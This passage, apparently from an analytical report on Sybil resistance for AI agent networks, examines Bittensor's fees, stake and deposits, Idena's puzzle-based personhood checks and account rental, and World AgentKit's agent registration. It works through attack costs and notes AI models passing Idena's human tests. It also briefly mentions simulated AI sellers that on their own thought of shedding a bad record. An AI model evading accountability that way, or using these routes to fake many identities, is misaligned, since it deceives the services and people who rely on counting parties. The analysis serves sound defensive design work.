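Fake identities can also do harm by making an answer look popular, if other agents copy what they take to be the majority or expert view. Johnson's simulation, in which 100 agents of seven types voted on 1,000 entries, gives some idea of how much copying can matter. Ten of the agents agreed with whichever voter had the highest reputation. When reviewers couldn't see one another's votes until voting closed, 82.6% of the accepted entries were good. When they could, the share fell to 74.4%. In a harsher version, where only a quarter of the agents were honest, the share fell from 80.7% to 72.1%. Hiding votes made more difference than any other feature he tested, including reputation weights.

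His agents were simple programs with fixed habits, so these figures don't show how easily language models would follow a false majority. Models may also agree without copying each other. Johnson points out that agents built on the same model tend to make the same mistakes, and hiding their votes from one another wouldn't prevent that. Ten such agents may provide little more evidence than one, even if ten separate people own them.

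### Attackers who change their methods

Johnson's simulation didn't test his limit on fake identities, because nobody could add identities to its closed population. The agents he called "adaptive", one of seven types, followed a fixed plan of building trust and then exploiting it. He left attackers who respond to the defences for later work. The clique in Krishanamachari and Rajesh's simulation likewise kept inflating usage after the ranking had begun to discount it, though a real operator could have switched to inflating success reports.

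A simulation with a fixed attacker measures how well a defence works against that attacker. An attacker who can see the rules will look for the case where the defence works worst, and repeating the same scripted attack won't find that case. Language models make this search easier. *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* warns that agents that can reason may find loopholes and develop new attacks. The simulated sellers are a small example, since they thought of shedding a bad record without being told to.

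A proof covers every strategy its assumptions allow, including ones nobody has thought of. Ramji and colleagues went further than a scripted test by calculating the cheapest attack within their model. An adaptive attacker would then target the assumptions, for instance by becoming one of the providers the buyer already trusts.

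## Bittensor: entry fees and stake in a network of AI services

Bittensor is a blockchain network on which AI services compete for payments in TAO, its own cryptocurrency. Jacob Steeves, a former Google engineer, founded it in 2019, according to Fortune (2025). Anyone can join with a new cryptographic key and no proof of who they are, so the network can't count the principals behind the keys. Its protection against Sybil attacks therefore has to come from charging for each identity and giving more influence to identities with more money staked on them.

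The network consists of subnets, each devoted to one task, such as generating images or collecting data. *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets* (2026) counted 128 active subnets in March 2026, when one TAO was worth about $345. On each subnet, miners do the work and validators score it. A miner may be much simpler than an agent, but the problem of one operator entering many times is the same. The network keeps creating new TAO and distributes it according to the scores. Miners and validators used to get 41% each and the subnet's owner 18%. Since October 2026, owners have been able to change that split within limits, according to Bittensor's *Network upgrades, in order*.

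### The price of a place

A subnet has 256 places by default, and validators can usually hold at most 64 of them. To take a place, a participant registers a key and pays a nonrefundable fee. Each registration raises the next fee by 26%, and the fee then falls continuously, halving every 72 minutes. By default, the fee stays between 0.0005 and 100 TAO (17 cents to $34,500 at the March price). The minimum is a little less than the average price of an American phone verification.

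If the subnet is full, the newcomer replaces whoever earns least. Bittensor's *Mining* guide says that newcomers normally have about 14 hours of protection from removal, and many subnets allow more. A key can hold only one place on each subnet, but an operator can use many keys.

The rising fee deters an attacker who registers quickly much more than one who spreads registrations out. Suppose an attacker wants 50 places on a quiet subnet where the fee is at its minimum and nobody else is registering. Buying them in quick succession would cost about 200 TAO, or $69,000, with the last place alone costing 41 TAO. But the fee takes only 24 minutes to fall back to its previous level after one registration, so Bittensor's *burn_half_life* gives 60 registrations a day as the rate at which the price holds steady. An attacker who buys one place every 24 minutes gets all 50 in about 20 hours for less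 than $9.

A quiet subnet usually has little worth taking. On a busy one, according to Bittensor's *Registration burn*, bidding should push the fee up to what a place is likely to earn. A fake miner that does no useful work would then lose money, but a copy of a good miner might not. Miners' rewards are proportional to their scores, so if a subnet has ten equally good miners, each gets a tenth. If one of them registers nine copies of its service and validators don't notice, it has ten of the 19 miners and gets 53% of the rewards. The copies may cost very little to run, and then their operator can outbid an honest newcomer who still has to build a service.

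A new miner also earns less than an identical established one until it has built up a record with validators. This resembles the dues in Friedman and Resnick's model and gives miners a reason to keep their keys. The network withholds mining rewards from keys associated with a subnet's owner, but an owner could presumably get around this with an unconnected wallet, as with ERC-8004's ban on self-rating.

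The entry rules have changed repeatedly. According to Bittensor's *Announcements and Developments*, an overhaul in April 2026 removed a separate way to enter subnets by doing computing work. A newer Bittensor page, *network_pow_registration_allowed*, describes a similar route that requires no fee or deposit and is off by default. If turned on, it would bring back the kind of resource test whose limits Douceur described.

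### Splitting stake among many names

Validators' scores count in proportion to their stake, which includes TAO that other holders have delegated to them. For each miner, the network finds the highest score that validators with at least half the stake gave or exceeded, and lowers any higher scores to that level. It then adds up the scores, weighted by stake.

Suppose three validators with stakes of 40, 35 and 25 give a miner scores of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9. Validators with 60 of the 100 units gave at least 0.3, but the one that gave 0.9 has only 25, so the network cuts its score to 0.3. If the third validator secretly owned the miner, it would gain little from inflating the score. But if it held half the stake, its score would become the limit, and the network would cut nothing.

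Using more validator names wouldn't avoid this rule. Suppose a principal divides a stake of *s* equally among *k* identities, so that each has *s*/*k*. When influence is proportional to stake, their total influence is *k* × *s*/*k* = *s*, the same as before the split. If influence instead grows as the square root of stake, the total is *k* × √(*s*/*k*) = √*k* × √*s*, so splitting multiplies influence by √*k*. The table shows this for a stake of 100 and 25 identities, along with two other rules that reduce the weight of large stakes.

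| Influence of a stake *s* | One identity with 100 | 25 identities with 4 each | Gain from splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| *s* | 100 | 100 | None |
| √*s* | 10 | 50 | 5 times |
| Natural logarithm of 1 + *s* | 4.6 | 40.2 | 8.7 times |
| *s*, up to a cap of 4 | 4 | 100 | 25 times |

The square-root rule is attractive because 25 people with 4 units each have five times the combined influence of one person with 100. But that one person can get the same increase by splitting the 100 units across 25 keys, because the network can't distinguish keys with one owner from keys with many. A rule that gave large stakes more than proportional weight would instead reward participants for pooling their stakes under one key.

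Making influence proportional to stake avoids both problems, but one owner with 100 units outvotes 99 people with one unit each, even if everyone's identity is checked. That might be acceptable where the richest participants also have the most to lose from bad decisions. It would be a poor way to count complaints about an agent or to find out what most users think.

### How concentrated the stake is

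Lui and Sun (2025), in *Bittensor Protocol*, measured how much power the proportional rule had given to a few participants. They used 6,664,830 daily records of wallets' stakes, rewards and performance on 64 subnets, from March 2023 to February 2025. The records covered 121,567 wallets. (Both authors work for FLock.io, another company in decentralised AI.)

On the median subnet, the top 1% of wallets held 90% of the stake. Their share ranged from 38% to nearly 100%, and was below half on only three subnets. Rewards were less concentrated. The top 1% of wallets received 24% of rewards on the median subnet, and their share ranged from 12% to 56%. On more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1% of wallets together held 51% of the stake.

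The wallet percentages exaggerate the problem, however. Some subnets in the study had 10,000 to 20,000 wallets, far more than the 256 places available at any one time, so these must include past participants. The top 1% of 10,000 wallets is 100 wallets, more than a subnet's usual maximum of 64 validators, so a subnet could look extremely concentrated even if all its validators had equal stakes. Miners also don't need a large stake to do their job, so it is unsurprising that most have little.

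The figure for validators alone is more useful. Lui and Sun calculated the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of everyone's shares, which tiny holders barely affect. Its median for validators' stakes was 0.06, about what 17 equal validators would produce, and nine of those 17 would have a majority. That is still very concentrated for a network anyone can join, though a validator may be voting with money from many delegators, who can move it elsewhere.

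Rewards also followed stake closely. The correlation between the two was about 0.80 to 0.95 for validators, as expected, since the formula for their rewards includes their stake. For miners it was 0.50 to 0.80, while the correlation between their rewards and validators' trust in their work was only 0.10 to 0.30. Lui and Sun conclude that money matters more than quality. But the miners' figures are weak evidence that the rich have an unfair advantage, because the network pays miners by adding to their stake. Successful miners would therefore have larger stakes even if stake did nothing to help them earn.

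To make a takeover harder, the paper proposes ignoring any stake above the 88th percentile. Applied to past data, this cap raised the share of wallets needed for a majority from 1–2% to about 20%. However, the test treats the existing wallets as fixed. Their owners had no reason to split large stakes while influence was proportional to stake, but a cap would give them one, as the last row of the table shows. The limit of 64 validator places would restrict splitting somewhat, but an owner who filled 25 of those places would also crowd out other validators. The network would then look much less concentrated even though the same person still controlled it.

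The data end the day before a major change to how the network values subnets, so they don't describe the present system. More recent figures come from FlowSniper Research's *Root Reborn*, which says that four validators "win" 91% of 128 subnets and that one of them wins 52%. The figures are from FlowSniper's own earlier reports, and *Root Reborn* doesn't define winning. FlowSniper discloses that it runs a validator. Its figures suggest that the same few validators lead on most subnets, but they don't show that any one has a majority or that they act together.

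Other networks that weight votes by stake have similar problems. *The Impact of Blockchain Governance on Network Scaling* (2026) counted the fewest validators that together held more than one-third of the voting power, enough to halt a network. The count was 22 on Monad, nine on Juno and seven on Sei. The Sei Foundation ran two of the ten largest validators on its own network, so these counts can overstate the number of separate parties.

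### Validators who copy the answers

Weighting scores by stake doesn't guarantee that validators judge independently. Bittensor's *Yuma Consensus* explains that validators earn more when their scores agree with those of other validators, weighted by stake. This discourages validators from favouring their friends, but it also lets them profit by copying everyone else's scores instead of doing the work.

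Opentensor's *Weight Copying in Bittensor* (2024), a working paper from the network's developers, reported that some validators were copying others' scores and getting equal or higher rewards. If one validator evaluates a miner carefully and nine copy it, the network records ten matching scores based on one evaluation. A mistake by the first validator can then look like a consensus, even though no one intended to deceive anyone about the miner.

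The developers responded by keeping scores secret for a while. Each validator first publishes a hash of its scores, which commits the validator to them without revealing them, and publishes the scores later. A copier who needs to submit before then has only old scores to use. This works if miners' performance changes enough to make old scores wrong. The paper's proof covers one round and assumes the correct scores change at random, so it doesn't show that copying fails on a subnet where the same miners do well every day.

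Copying also has to earn well below the typical return before a validator would stop. A copier that gave up and delegated its stake to an honest validator would have to pay a commission, which at the time was 18% of the rewards by default. Opentensor therefore calculated that copying could still be worthwhile when it earned as little as 82% of the typical return. In 2025, Lui and Sun were still recommending changes to discourage copying.

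Validators who coordinate openly would be harder to catch than copiers. Secrecy would not affect them, because they could agree on false scores before publishing their hashes. Reducing outlying scores protects against such a group only while the group has less than half the stake, so concentration of stake matters even if most validators are currently honest.

### Fees, deposits and slashing

A non-refundable entry fee can make it unprofitable to register many useless identities, but it can't influence what an operator does afterward, because good behaviour won't bring the money back. A refundable deposit can influence later behaviour if misconduct affects the refund. Slashing goes further by confiscating the deposit for a specific offence.

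Since July 2026, Bittensor subnets have been able to require a deposit from miners, though the option is off by default. The network burns part of the registration price and locks the rest, which it releases at a fixed rate as the miner earns rewards. If validators decide that a miner is cheating, they stop scoring it, so it earns nothing and the remaining deposit stays locked. This isn't slashing in the strict sense because, as Taostats' *Miner registration collateral* points out, the network never destroys the deposit, and validators can release more of it by resuming their scores.

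Bittensor's *The V437 Upgrade* (2026) gives a formula for a cheating miner's profit. Let *E* be what the miner earns before being caught, *T* the registration price, *p* the share of the price that is locked, and *k* the amount released for each unit earned. The profit is

*E* + min(*k* × *E*, *p* × *T*) − *T*

In Bittensor's example, a miner submits stock trades that look excellent for months because they hide a risk of collapse, and it earns 80 TAO before the collapse. With a nonrefundable entry fee of 10 TAO, its profit is 70. Bittensor proposes locking 9 of the 10 as a deposit and releasing 0.2 for each TAO earned, and says that most of the deposit would still be locked when validators caught the miner. But the miner gets the whole deposit back after earning 45 TAO (9 / 0.2). By the time it has earned 80, its profit is 79, so the deposit makes cheating more profitable.

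This is because the deposit replaced most of the fee. A deposit helps if the subnet keeps the fee and requires the deposit as well, as in the last row below.

| Charge on entry | Cost to an honest miner who stays long enough | Profit of a miner caught after earning 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Fee of 10 | 10 | 70 |
| Fee of 1 and deposit of 9 | 1 | 79 |
| Fee of 10 and deposit of 90 | 10 | −4 |

The larger deposit deters this cheater without raising an honest miner's permanent costs. But a miner must first come up with 100 TAO, about $34,500 at the March price, and then earn 450 TAO to recover the full deposit. Because the deposit penalizes leaving early for any reason, an honest miner who earns 80 TAO and then leaves, or is displaced by a better competitor and never returns, loses 4 TAO, the same as the cheater.

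A banned miner can come back with a new key by paying the full price again. The July upgrade also records when a miner replaces one key with another, so that validators can link the new key to the old one's conduct. This record can't link a banned miner to a key that the same person generates from scratch.

### Who decides what to slash

Slashing requires a provable offence and a person or program that can judge the proof. Ethereum has both for certain offences by its validators, which process transactions rather than score AI services. If a validator signs two contradictory votes, the signatures prove the offence, and software can check them without anyone having to judge the validator's intent.

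Most of what could go wrong with an AI agent leaves no such proof. A signed message can prove that an agent recommended a medicine, but not that the recommendation was negligent. Rerunning the task may produce a different answer, and even the same answer could be wrong. ERC-8004 was designed to allow validators to rerun jobs with their own money at stake, but someone would still have to decide when those validators were wrong.

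Bittensor's *Registration collateral* says that the chain "never adjudicates miner behavior." Validators decide what counts as cheating and punish it by withholding scores, with each validator's decision weighted by its stake. Where a few validators hold most of the stake, those few decide which miners are punished. They can correct a mistake by scoring the miner again, but the miner has no independent body to appeal to. Validators don't receive the frozen deposits, so they have one less reason to ban an honest miner.

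Hidden tests might provide better evidence where a subnet can prepare questions with known answers. Opentensor suggests making the penalty for failing a test inversely proportional to how often tests occur. If cheating saves $1 per job and one job in 100 is a test, the penalty has to be about $100 to make cheating unprofitable. The deposit must therefore be much larger than the gain from one dishonest job.

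Splitting can also reduce what a principal risks, even under a proportional rule. *Consolidation incentives in Orbit/Vorbit SSF*, a proposal for Ethereum, notes that a staking pool might prefer several small validators because a faulty setup would put only a small part of its money at risk. A principal with 100 units split evenly across 25 names has the influence of all 100 but loses at most 4 when one name is caught. Ethereum reduces this advantage by increasing the penalty when many validators offend at about the same time.

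### Harms larger than the deposit

However well the judging works, slashing can't take more than a participant has deposited. An agent that steals $50,000 is still $49,000 ahead after losing a $1,000 deposit. It might steal that money from a hundred customers who each trusted it with $500 and considered the deposit more than enough, even though the same deposit was supposed to protect all of them.

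The limit also weakens the incentive to be careful. If an agent's mistake could cost a client $1 million but the agent's operator can lose only $1,000, the operator has little financial reason to spend $10,000 on preventing it, apart from the fear of losing future business. The deposit also may not compensate the client, as on Bittensor, where frozen deposits aren't used to compensate anyone.

Stake therefore gives accountability only up to a fixed amount. Its defenders can reply that a deposit smaller than the harm can still deter deliberate cheating if it exceeds what the cheater expects to gain, after allowing for the chance of getting caught. Many harmful acts gain the cheater little, and a cheater may also lose an established place and its future income. Deposits reduced cheating in the simulated market of AI buyers and sellers described earlier. In Bittensor, an attack can also reduce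 the value of the attacker's own deposit, because it is held in the subnet's token, but this would reduce the value of honest miners' deposits too.

Subnets can also match deposits to the amount at risk. Bittensor's documentation describes a scheme for Lium, a marketplace for renting graphics processors, in which a miner locks 25 of the subnet's tokens for each machine it offers. A miner who withdraws a rented machine gets no further scores, so the rest of its deposit stays frozen. A miner who wants to leave can finish its existing rentals and gradually recover the deposit. A principal who divides 100 machines among 25 names needs the same total deposit as one who lists them under one name. Nobody has to know who the principal is, and the scheme can work between strangers in countries whose courts would never enforce a small claim.

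This is a strong reply for services where the greatest possible loss is small and easy to estimate. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) similarly suggests that economic bonds may be enough for lower-risk agents that assist people, while autonomous agents in high-stakes work need stronger guarantees. An agent with access to a company's bank account or main database could cause losses that no one can estimate in advance, and a deposit large enough to cover them would exclude most honest operators. A court can make a company pay from assets it never locked up as a deposit, but only if the victim can find out which company to sue.

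## Idena: proof of personhood when people rent out their accounts

On Bittensor, people with more money have more influence. The founders of Idena, a blockchain that opened in August 2019, wanted every verified person to have one vote and an equal reward, however rich they were. People join Idena by invitation and show that they are human by solving picture puzzles at the same time as everyone else. They don't have to provide documents or biometrics.

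### A test that everyone takes at once

Each puzzle, known as a flip, shows the same four pictures in two orders. One order tells a story, such as someone mixing flour, frying the dough and ending up with pancakes, while the other makes no sense. Participants create the puzzles themselves from random pairs of words, and Idena's documentation says the pictures stay encrypted until the session starts, so nobody can solve them early. Each participant then has two minutes to solve six puzzles.

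Sessions take place every one to three weeks, and anyone who keeps missing or failing them loses their account. Holding each session at the same time for everyone matters as much as the puzzles, because it stops one person from taking the test under many names in turn. Ford's *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy* (2020) points out that expiry dates alone would not prevent this, since that person could retake the test for each account. If a session took 15 minutes, including preparation, and was required every two weeks, someone who could choose the times could keep up 320 accounts by working 40 hours a week. Idena's designers think that when everyone has the same two minutes, an exceptionally quick person might manage two accounts, or very rarely three, though this estimate is anecdotal.

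Idena thus met Douceur's requirement for simultaneous tests without gathering people in one place. The fixed hour suits some places better than others. Until 2023 it was 13:30 UTC, which is 8:30 p.m. in Jakarta but 5:30 or 6:30 a.m. in California.

### Renting instead of selling

Accounts earned Idena's cryptocurrency, IDNA, half of it for the sessions and half for running a node, the software that maintains the blockchain. *The Silent Strings of Proof of Personhood* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024) puts the median reward at $14 per account per round between January 2020 and May 2022, with a range from $1.60 to $98. Nikulin is a founder of Idena, and he and Berman hold IDNA, so neither has an obvious reason to exaggerate Idena's failure.

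Idena had prepared for people selling their accounts. It locked a fifth of all earnings as stake, which the owner could withdraw only by closing the account. Buying an account was risky because a seller who kept a copy of the private key could take the buyer's money, then close the account and withdraw the stake. The buyer would also have to pass the puzzles every few weeks. According to the study, these measures discouraged sales.

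Renting avoided both problems. An organiser could keep the keys and the rewards while paying people to take the test repeatedly. During 2020, Idena's team noticed groups of accounts sending their earnings to the same address at the same time. Then people began using altered versions of Idena's software that let them take the test without seeing their key. In December 2020, a Russian organiser told the team about a "human pool" of more than 500 people, who took the test for pay in local currency or found others to do it.

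Ohlhaver and colleagues had no records of what organisers paid, so they used estimated local wages of 72 cents an hour in Indonesia and $2.18 in Russia. At those rates, a 15-minute session would cost an organiser 18 or 55 cents, against a median reward of $14. They say that organisers could keep between 2 and 55 times a participant's market wage. But their own figures give a maximum of 77 times, so the 55 is probably the organiser's earnings in dollars per hour, mistaken for a multiple. The paper also gives the length of the work as 30 minutes in one passage and 15 in another, and the longer time would halve the hourly figures.

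### Bringing the organisers into the open

Idena first responded in December 2020 by adding watermarks with its web address to the test screen. These were supposed to alert people who were using an organiser's software and to stop organisers from saving puzzles for later. The suspicious transfers continued. Many participants may not have understood the watermark or cared about it, and an organiser could easily replace any who did.

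In March 2021 Idena began letting accounts join a declared pool, which ran one node and had one vote however many members it had. This made many organisers visible and cut their votes, but it also cut their costs. Let *a* be the number of accounts, *c* and *m* the session and node rewards for each, *t* the cost of a participant's time and *n* the cost of a node. An organiser's profit changed from

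*a* × (*c* + *m* − *t* − *n*)

to

*a* × (*c* + *m* − *t*) − *n*

Renting a server for one node cost about $7 to $10 a month, according to *IIP-5*, a proposal to change Idena's rules (midenaio, 2022). An organiser with 500 accounts would therefore have saved at least $3,400 a month by declaring them. People with a single account still had to pay for a whole node or join somebody's pool. Between June 2021 and May 2022, accounts outside any pool fell from 62% of the network to 27%, while pools of more than 15 accounts grew from 22% to 61%.

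### Who held the keys

Ohlhaver and colleagues used Idena's public transaction records to examine by hand all 31 declared pools that had ever had more than 100 accounts, looking for signs that the operator held the members' private keys. In every pool, many accounts had joined or closed at the same moment or one right after another, as if one person were signing for all of them. In nearly every pool, accounts had also sent the operator money they had earned before joining, and so before the operator had done anything for them.

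The study's other signs are weaker. Operators kept the pool's rewards and collected the stake of closed accounts, but Idena's rules let any pool operator do both without a member's key.

Transfers of money between the 31 pools suggested that they belonged to 23 organisers. The table shows approximate shares in May 2022, soon after the network peaked at 15,778 accounts.

| | Accounts | Rewards |
|---|---|---|
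| Outside any pool | 27% | 18% |
| In pools of up to 15 | 12% | 12% |
| In pools of more than 15 | 61% | 70% |
| Held by the 23 organisers | 40% | 48% |
| Held by the three largest organisers | 19% | 24% |

The 40% could be too low, because the researchers did not examine 84 pools of 15 to 100 accounts each, which held another 21.5% of the network. The figure would also leave out any organiser who never declared a pool.

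It is harder to say how many of these people were being exploited. Some members may have handed over their keys willingly, as people leave money with a broker. Ohlhaver and colleagues doubt it, because they found no advertisements for such a service and no complaints from dissatisfied customers. This is weak evidence, since satisfied customers would not have complained. Stronger evidence is that the Russian organiser and an Indonesian one, who together held about 14% of accounts, openly said they paid people to take the test. An Egyptian operator posted a video of children taking part, though it is unclear whether they were paid or thought it was a game. Consent doesn't change the number of independent parties, because either way 23 organisers controlled what the network recorded as about 6,000 separate people.

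### Paying by stake

Organisers had less power over votes because each pool had only one, but they could get around this rule by releasing accounts. In November 2021 a vote on a software upgrade stalled just short of the threshold. *IIP-3* (Zen, 2022) describes how two pools released a large number of accounts, which voted for the upgrade and rejoined once it had passed. The study, however, reports that nobody was seen using this tactic. Idena then made released accounts wait at least two full rounds before their votes counted. *IIP-8* (Zen, 2022) later made it easier for people to leave a large pool and form one with family or friends, but did not restore their votes any sooner.

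Ohlhaver and colleagues say that accounts outside pools held 89% of the voting power in May 2022. That figure appears to include every such account, but only accounts with a running node could vote on upgrades. Two months later, midenaio counted 932 active nodes, of which 618 (66%) belonged to people outside pools. People outside pools therefore still had enough votes to change the rules against the pool organisers' interests.

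The changes tied rewards to stake. Organisers usually sold their earnings at once, so their accounts held little beyond the compulsory fifth. In March 2022, *IIP-4* (midenaio, 2022) proposed replacing a bonus for older accounts with one proportional to stake raised to the power 0.9. Like the square-root rule discussed for Bittensor, this favours anyone who splits their money, but only slightly. Dividing a stake among *k* accounts multiplies the bonus by *k* to the power 0.1, so using 1,000 accounts only doubles it. The proposal openly encouraged pools to spread money across their accounts, partly because an account with more stake is riskier to buy.

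*IIP-5* extended the same formula to node rewards in July. In a simulation of one round, the share of rewards going to operators of pools with more than 50 accounts fell from 47% to 32%, and the share going to people outside pools rose from 6% to 22%. Idena weakened the operators by giving up equal rewards, and most of the gain outside pools went to people who already held a lot of IDNA. The average reward for the 419 people with the smallest stakes fell from 46 IDNA to 44, while the average for the three with the largest rose from 49 to 3,655.

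Two of the three largest organisers left. One, whose identity is unknown, disappeared after *IIP-5*, and the Indonesian one closed its pool after two further changes tied rewards for invitations and extra puzzles to stake. The timing suggests the changes worked, but the price of IDNA had also been falling, which would have made renting less profitable anyway. The network had already shrunk to about 11,000 accounts by July.

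People kept finding new ways to exploit the rewards. In 2023, some used invitations that came with large bonuses, kept the account just long enough to become verified, then closed it to cash out and looked for another invitation. *IIP-12* (midenaio, 2023) proposed locking those bonuses for ten rounds.

### A real human and somebody else's key

Idena's test shows that a human was solving puzzles for an account during a particular two minutes. For the next one to three weeks, anyone with the private key can vote, move money or join a pool in that account's name, and the network can't detect whether that person is the one who solved the puzzles. An organiser with 500 rented accounts has carried out a Sybil attack even though 500 different people passed the test.

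Some participants never knew a key existed, and others had a copy but didn't understand what it was for. Better cryptography would not have helped either group. A "proof of complete knowledge" shows that someone can use a key freely and hasn't locked it inside a program that sells their vote, but an organiser could pass that check because the organiser does have full use of the key. Testing the person again before every vote would not be enough either, since someone who takes the test for wages can also vote as instructed for wages.

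With a session every two weeks and the wages assumed above, keeping one rented account verified for a year would cost about $4.70 in Indonesia or $14 in Russia, before the organiser's own expenses. That is far more than the 10 cents for a phone verification code to open an account on X, but it is still cheap for a vote on anything important. As with phone numbers, an attacker can buy from the cheapest country. On Idena, the rewards covered the attacker's cost.

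### Discounting people who act together

Ohlhaver and colleagues conclude that a single worldwide count of humans is the wrong goal. They would prefer many overlapping identity systems, based on the groups people belong to, and voting that accounts for who tends to agree with whom. A proposal would gain more from the support of people who usually disagree than from the same number of people who always vote together. If 500 rented accounts voted identically, they would count for little more than one vote. Ohlhaver and colleagues would combine this approach with peer prediction, a family of methods that reward honest answers when nobody can check them directly. They also hope that people who talk to a wider range of others will be harder to control.

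The paper only sketches these ideas, and its own evidence casts doubt on them. Idena could discount pools because organisers had declared them, which they did to save money on servers. Where votes are worth more than those savings, an organiser would keep the accounts separate, make them disagree on minor matters, and have them vote together when it mattered. Ohlhaver and colleagues expect organisers to start hiding their pools once they lose something by being detected. The method would also need detailed records of people's connections and opinions, which is uncomfortably close to the surveillance the paper warns against. And it would penalise honest people who agree with one another, such as tenants of the same bad landlord.

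These methods also don't fit every use of identity. Support from opposing groups may be a good reason to adopt a policy, but it can't help a company decide how many free trials to give out.

A simpler response is to make each account worth less than the wages someone would have to pay to rent it. That may be possible for a forum or a free trial, but not for Idena, which had promised everyone an income. It would also be hard for any election with real consequences.

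### When machines can solve the puzzles

An organiser may not always need people. Ohlhaver and colleagues say that bots failed to create fake accounts up to May 2022, but the organisers were already making the puzzles easier for software. Their staff wrote puzzles for many accounts from templates, such as someone waking up or a painter at work, and midenaio warned in *IIP-7* (2022) that AI could learn to solve these. Idena had also begun adding visual noise to the pictures in August 2022 to confuse image recognition.

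*FLIP Reasoning Challenge* (Plesner, Kuzhagaliyev and Wattenhofer, 2025) tested AI models on puzzles from a set of 11,674 that Idena participants had already solved. Guessing would get half of them right. The best single model, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, scored 77.9% using only another model's short descriptions of the pictures, and a combination of 15 models reached 85.2%. People scored 95.3%, but that figure is slightly inflated because the right answer was whatever most people had chosen, and the researchers dropped puzzles on which people had not agreed.

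Idena requires a score of 75% for "verified" status, which comes with a vote, and 92% over at least 24 puzzles for its highest status, "human". GPT-4 Turbo averaged above 75%. With exactly 24 puzzles, 92% means getting at least 23 right. If each answer is independent, the combination of models would do this about 11% of the time and an average person 69%. The puzzles came from Idena's early rounds, before it added the noise, so later ones may be harder. But the models date from 2024 or earlier, and much stronger ones have since replaced them, so the scores are best read as a minimum.

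Raising the pass mark would not help for long, because the weakest honest participant has to be able to pass, as with Douceur's resource tests, and people aren't getting better at ordering pictures. Adding noise or tightening the time limits has the same drawback. A designer could switch to another task that current models do badly, but would have to replace it whenever the models caught up, and each replacement would have to be easy for nearly everyone, whatever their language or age.

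Holding the test at a fixed hour keeps one person from taking it for many accounts, but this fails if software can pass. An operator can run 1,000 copies of a model at 13:30, limited only by computing power and the supply of invitations. Verified accounts can issue invitations, so the fake ones could help bring in more.

Any test of what humans can do has this weakness, including tests taken at home under a strict time limit. The alternative is to check for a human body, either by gathering people in a room, as Ford and Strauss proposed, or by scanning their irises, as the company behind World ID does. People have resold World ID accounts too. A body is much harder to copy than the ability to solve a puzzle, but an organiser can still pay people to turn up.

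## World AgentKit: agents that carry their owner's proof of personhood

World, formerly Worldcoin, is an identity network that scans people's irises so that each person can join only once. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, founded it with Alex Blania and Max Novendstern, according to Unchained, and Tools for Humanity develops its technology. In March 2026 World released AgentKit, software that lets people who have passed the scan vouch for their AI agents. A service can then recognise that 1,000 agents belong to one person without learning who that person is. Altman has an interest in both sides of the problem, since OpenAI sells agents and World offers a way to count the people behind them.

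### From an iris to an anonymous code

The scanning device, a sphere with cameras inside called the Orb, photographs a person's irises, and software turns the pattern into an iris code, a long string of digits. Two photographs of the same eye rarely give exactly the same code, so World checks whether each new code is close enough to any earlier one and turns the person away if it is. Everyone else gets a World ID, a credential they control from their phone.

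A newcomer is more likely to be mistaken for someone already enrolled as the network grows. Suppose the codes of two different people wrongly match one time in a billion. With 18 million people enrolled, a newcomer's code is compared with 18 million others, and the chance of at least one false match is about 1.8%. If the rate were one in a trillion, that chance would be about 1 in 55,000. World could turn away fewer honest newcomers by requiring a closer match before rejecting someone, but then more people would manage to enrol twice.

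When someone uses a World ID, their phone produces a zero-knowledge proof, which shows cryptographically that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here, it proves that the phone controls a valid World ID and has correctly calculated a code, called a nullifier, from it. According to World's developer documentation on docs.rs, the nullifier depends on the person, the application asking for it and the action the person wants to take.

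Suppose Ana buys a concert ticket and her phone gives the ticket site a code, called a nullifier, of 7391. If she tries to buy another, her phone can only produce 7391 again, so the site refuses. When she joins a forum, her code there is 2056, and the two sites can't tell that both codes are hers. Nethermind's *Nullifier Tracking* notes that her code would also change if she took a different action on the same site, so a site that wants to enforce a lifelong ban has to ask for the same action every time. The nullifier is then close to the once-in-a-lifetime identifier that Friedman and Resnick wanted.

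docs.rs' *world-id-authenticator 0.9.0* documents software in which several servers help the phone calculate the code. The software can also make session proofs, which let a site recognise a returning user. Each session proof contains a code based on a random action, so one person produces a new code every time. A developer who counted these codes by mistake would count one visitor as many people.

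### From a person to an agent

An agent can't pass World's iris scan, so its owner has to register it. The owner runs a command that includes the agent's wallet address, scans a QR code with World's phone app and approves the request. A smart contract called AgentBook then records the wallet with an anonymous number, the humanId. Quartz reports that one person can register many agents. The contract gives all of them the same humanId, so they can be counted as one party.

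AgentBook also weakens the privacy that World ID provides. *Human-Verified Agent Email* (Pico, 2026) includes the code that the email service AgentLair uses to look up an agent. The lookup takes the wallet address and the blockchain as inputs, but nothing that identifies the service making the request. Two services that look up the same wallet in the same contract should therefore get the same humanId. If Ana's agents visit a ticket site and a forum, the sites can compare their logs and see that the agents share an owner, even if each agent has its own wallet.

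Anyone else who knows an agent's address can probably do the same, because the contract is on a public blockchain. The agent's payments are public too. According to Browserbase's *AgentKit by Tools for Humanity*, an agent can use one wallet both to pay and to prove it has a human owner. Using separate wallets hides the payments, but not the link between agents with the same humanId. If one of those agents reveals its owner's name, for instance by having something delivered, the others can be linked to that person too.

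World argues in a white paper quoted by Biometric Update that proof of personhood protects against surveillance when implemented well. A better implementation would give each service its own code for each owner. IPTF, an Ethereum project on privacy for institutions, explains that a code covering too much makes people traceable across services, while one covering too little can't enforce a limit. For a free trial, the right code might depend on the person, the service and the month. But the owner's phone would then need to produce a new code for every service each month, and an agent that uses 20 services would need 20 approvals. The owner could avoid this by giving the agent the secret used to generate the codes, but anyone who stole it could impersonate the owner everywhere.

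### One request at Exa

Exa, a web search service for software, gives agents with a registered owner some free requests. Exa's *World AgentKit* describes what happens when an agent sends a search without an account:

1. Exa replies with the web's status code 402, "Payment Required". The reply includes a price and a challenge containing Exa's address, the time and a random string.
2. The agent signs the challenge with its wallet's private key and sends the search again with the signature attached.
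3. Exa checks that the signature belongs to the wallet, then looks up the wallet in AgentBook to get the humanId.
4. If that person has used fewer than 100 free searches this month, Exa returns the results and adds one to the person's counter. If not, it asks for payment.

The random string stops an eavesdropper from reusing the signature. The signature is ordinary authentication, and any of the wallets that left false ratings under ERC-8004 could have produced one. Only the lookup in step 3 connects the wallet to a person.

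Exa counts searches and requests for web page contents separately, so a person can make up to 200 free requests a month. AgentLair gives each person three free emails in total. The table shows what one person would get from each offer, and what 1,000 agents would get if the services counted wallets instead of people.

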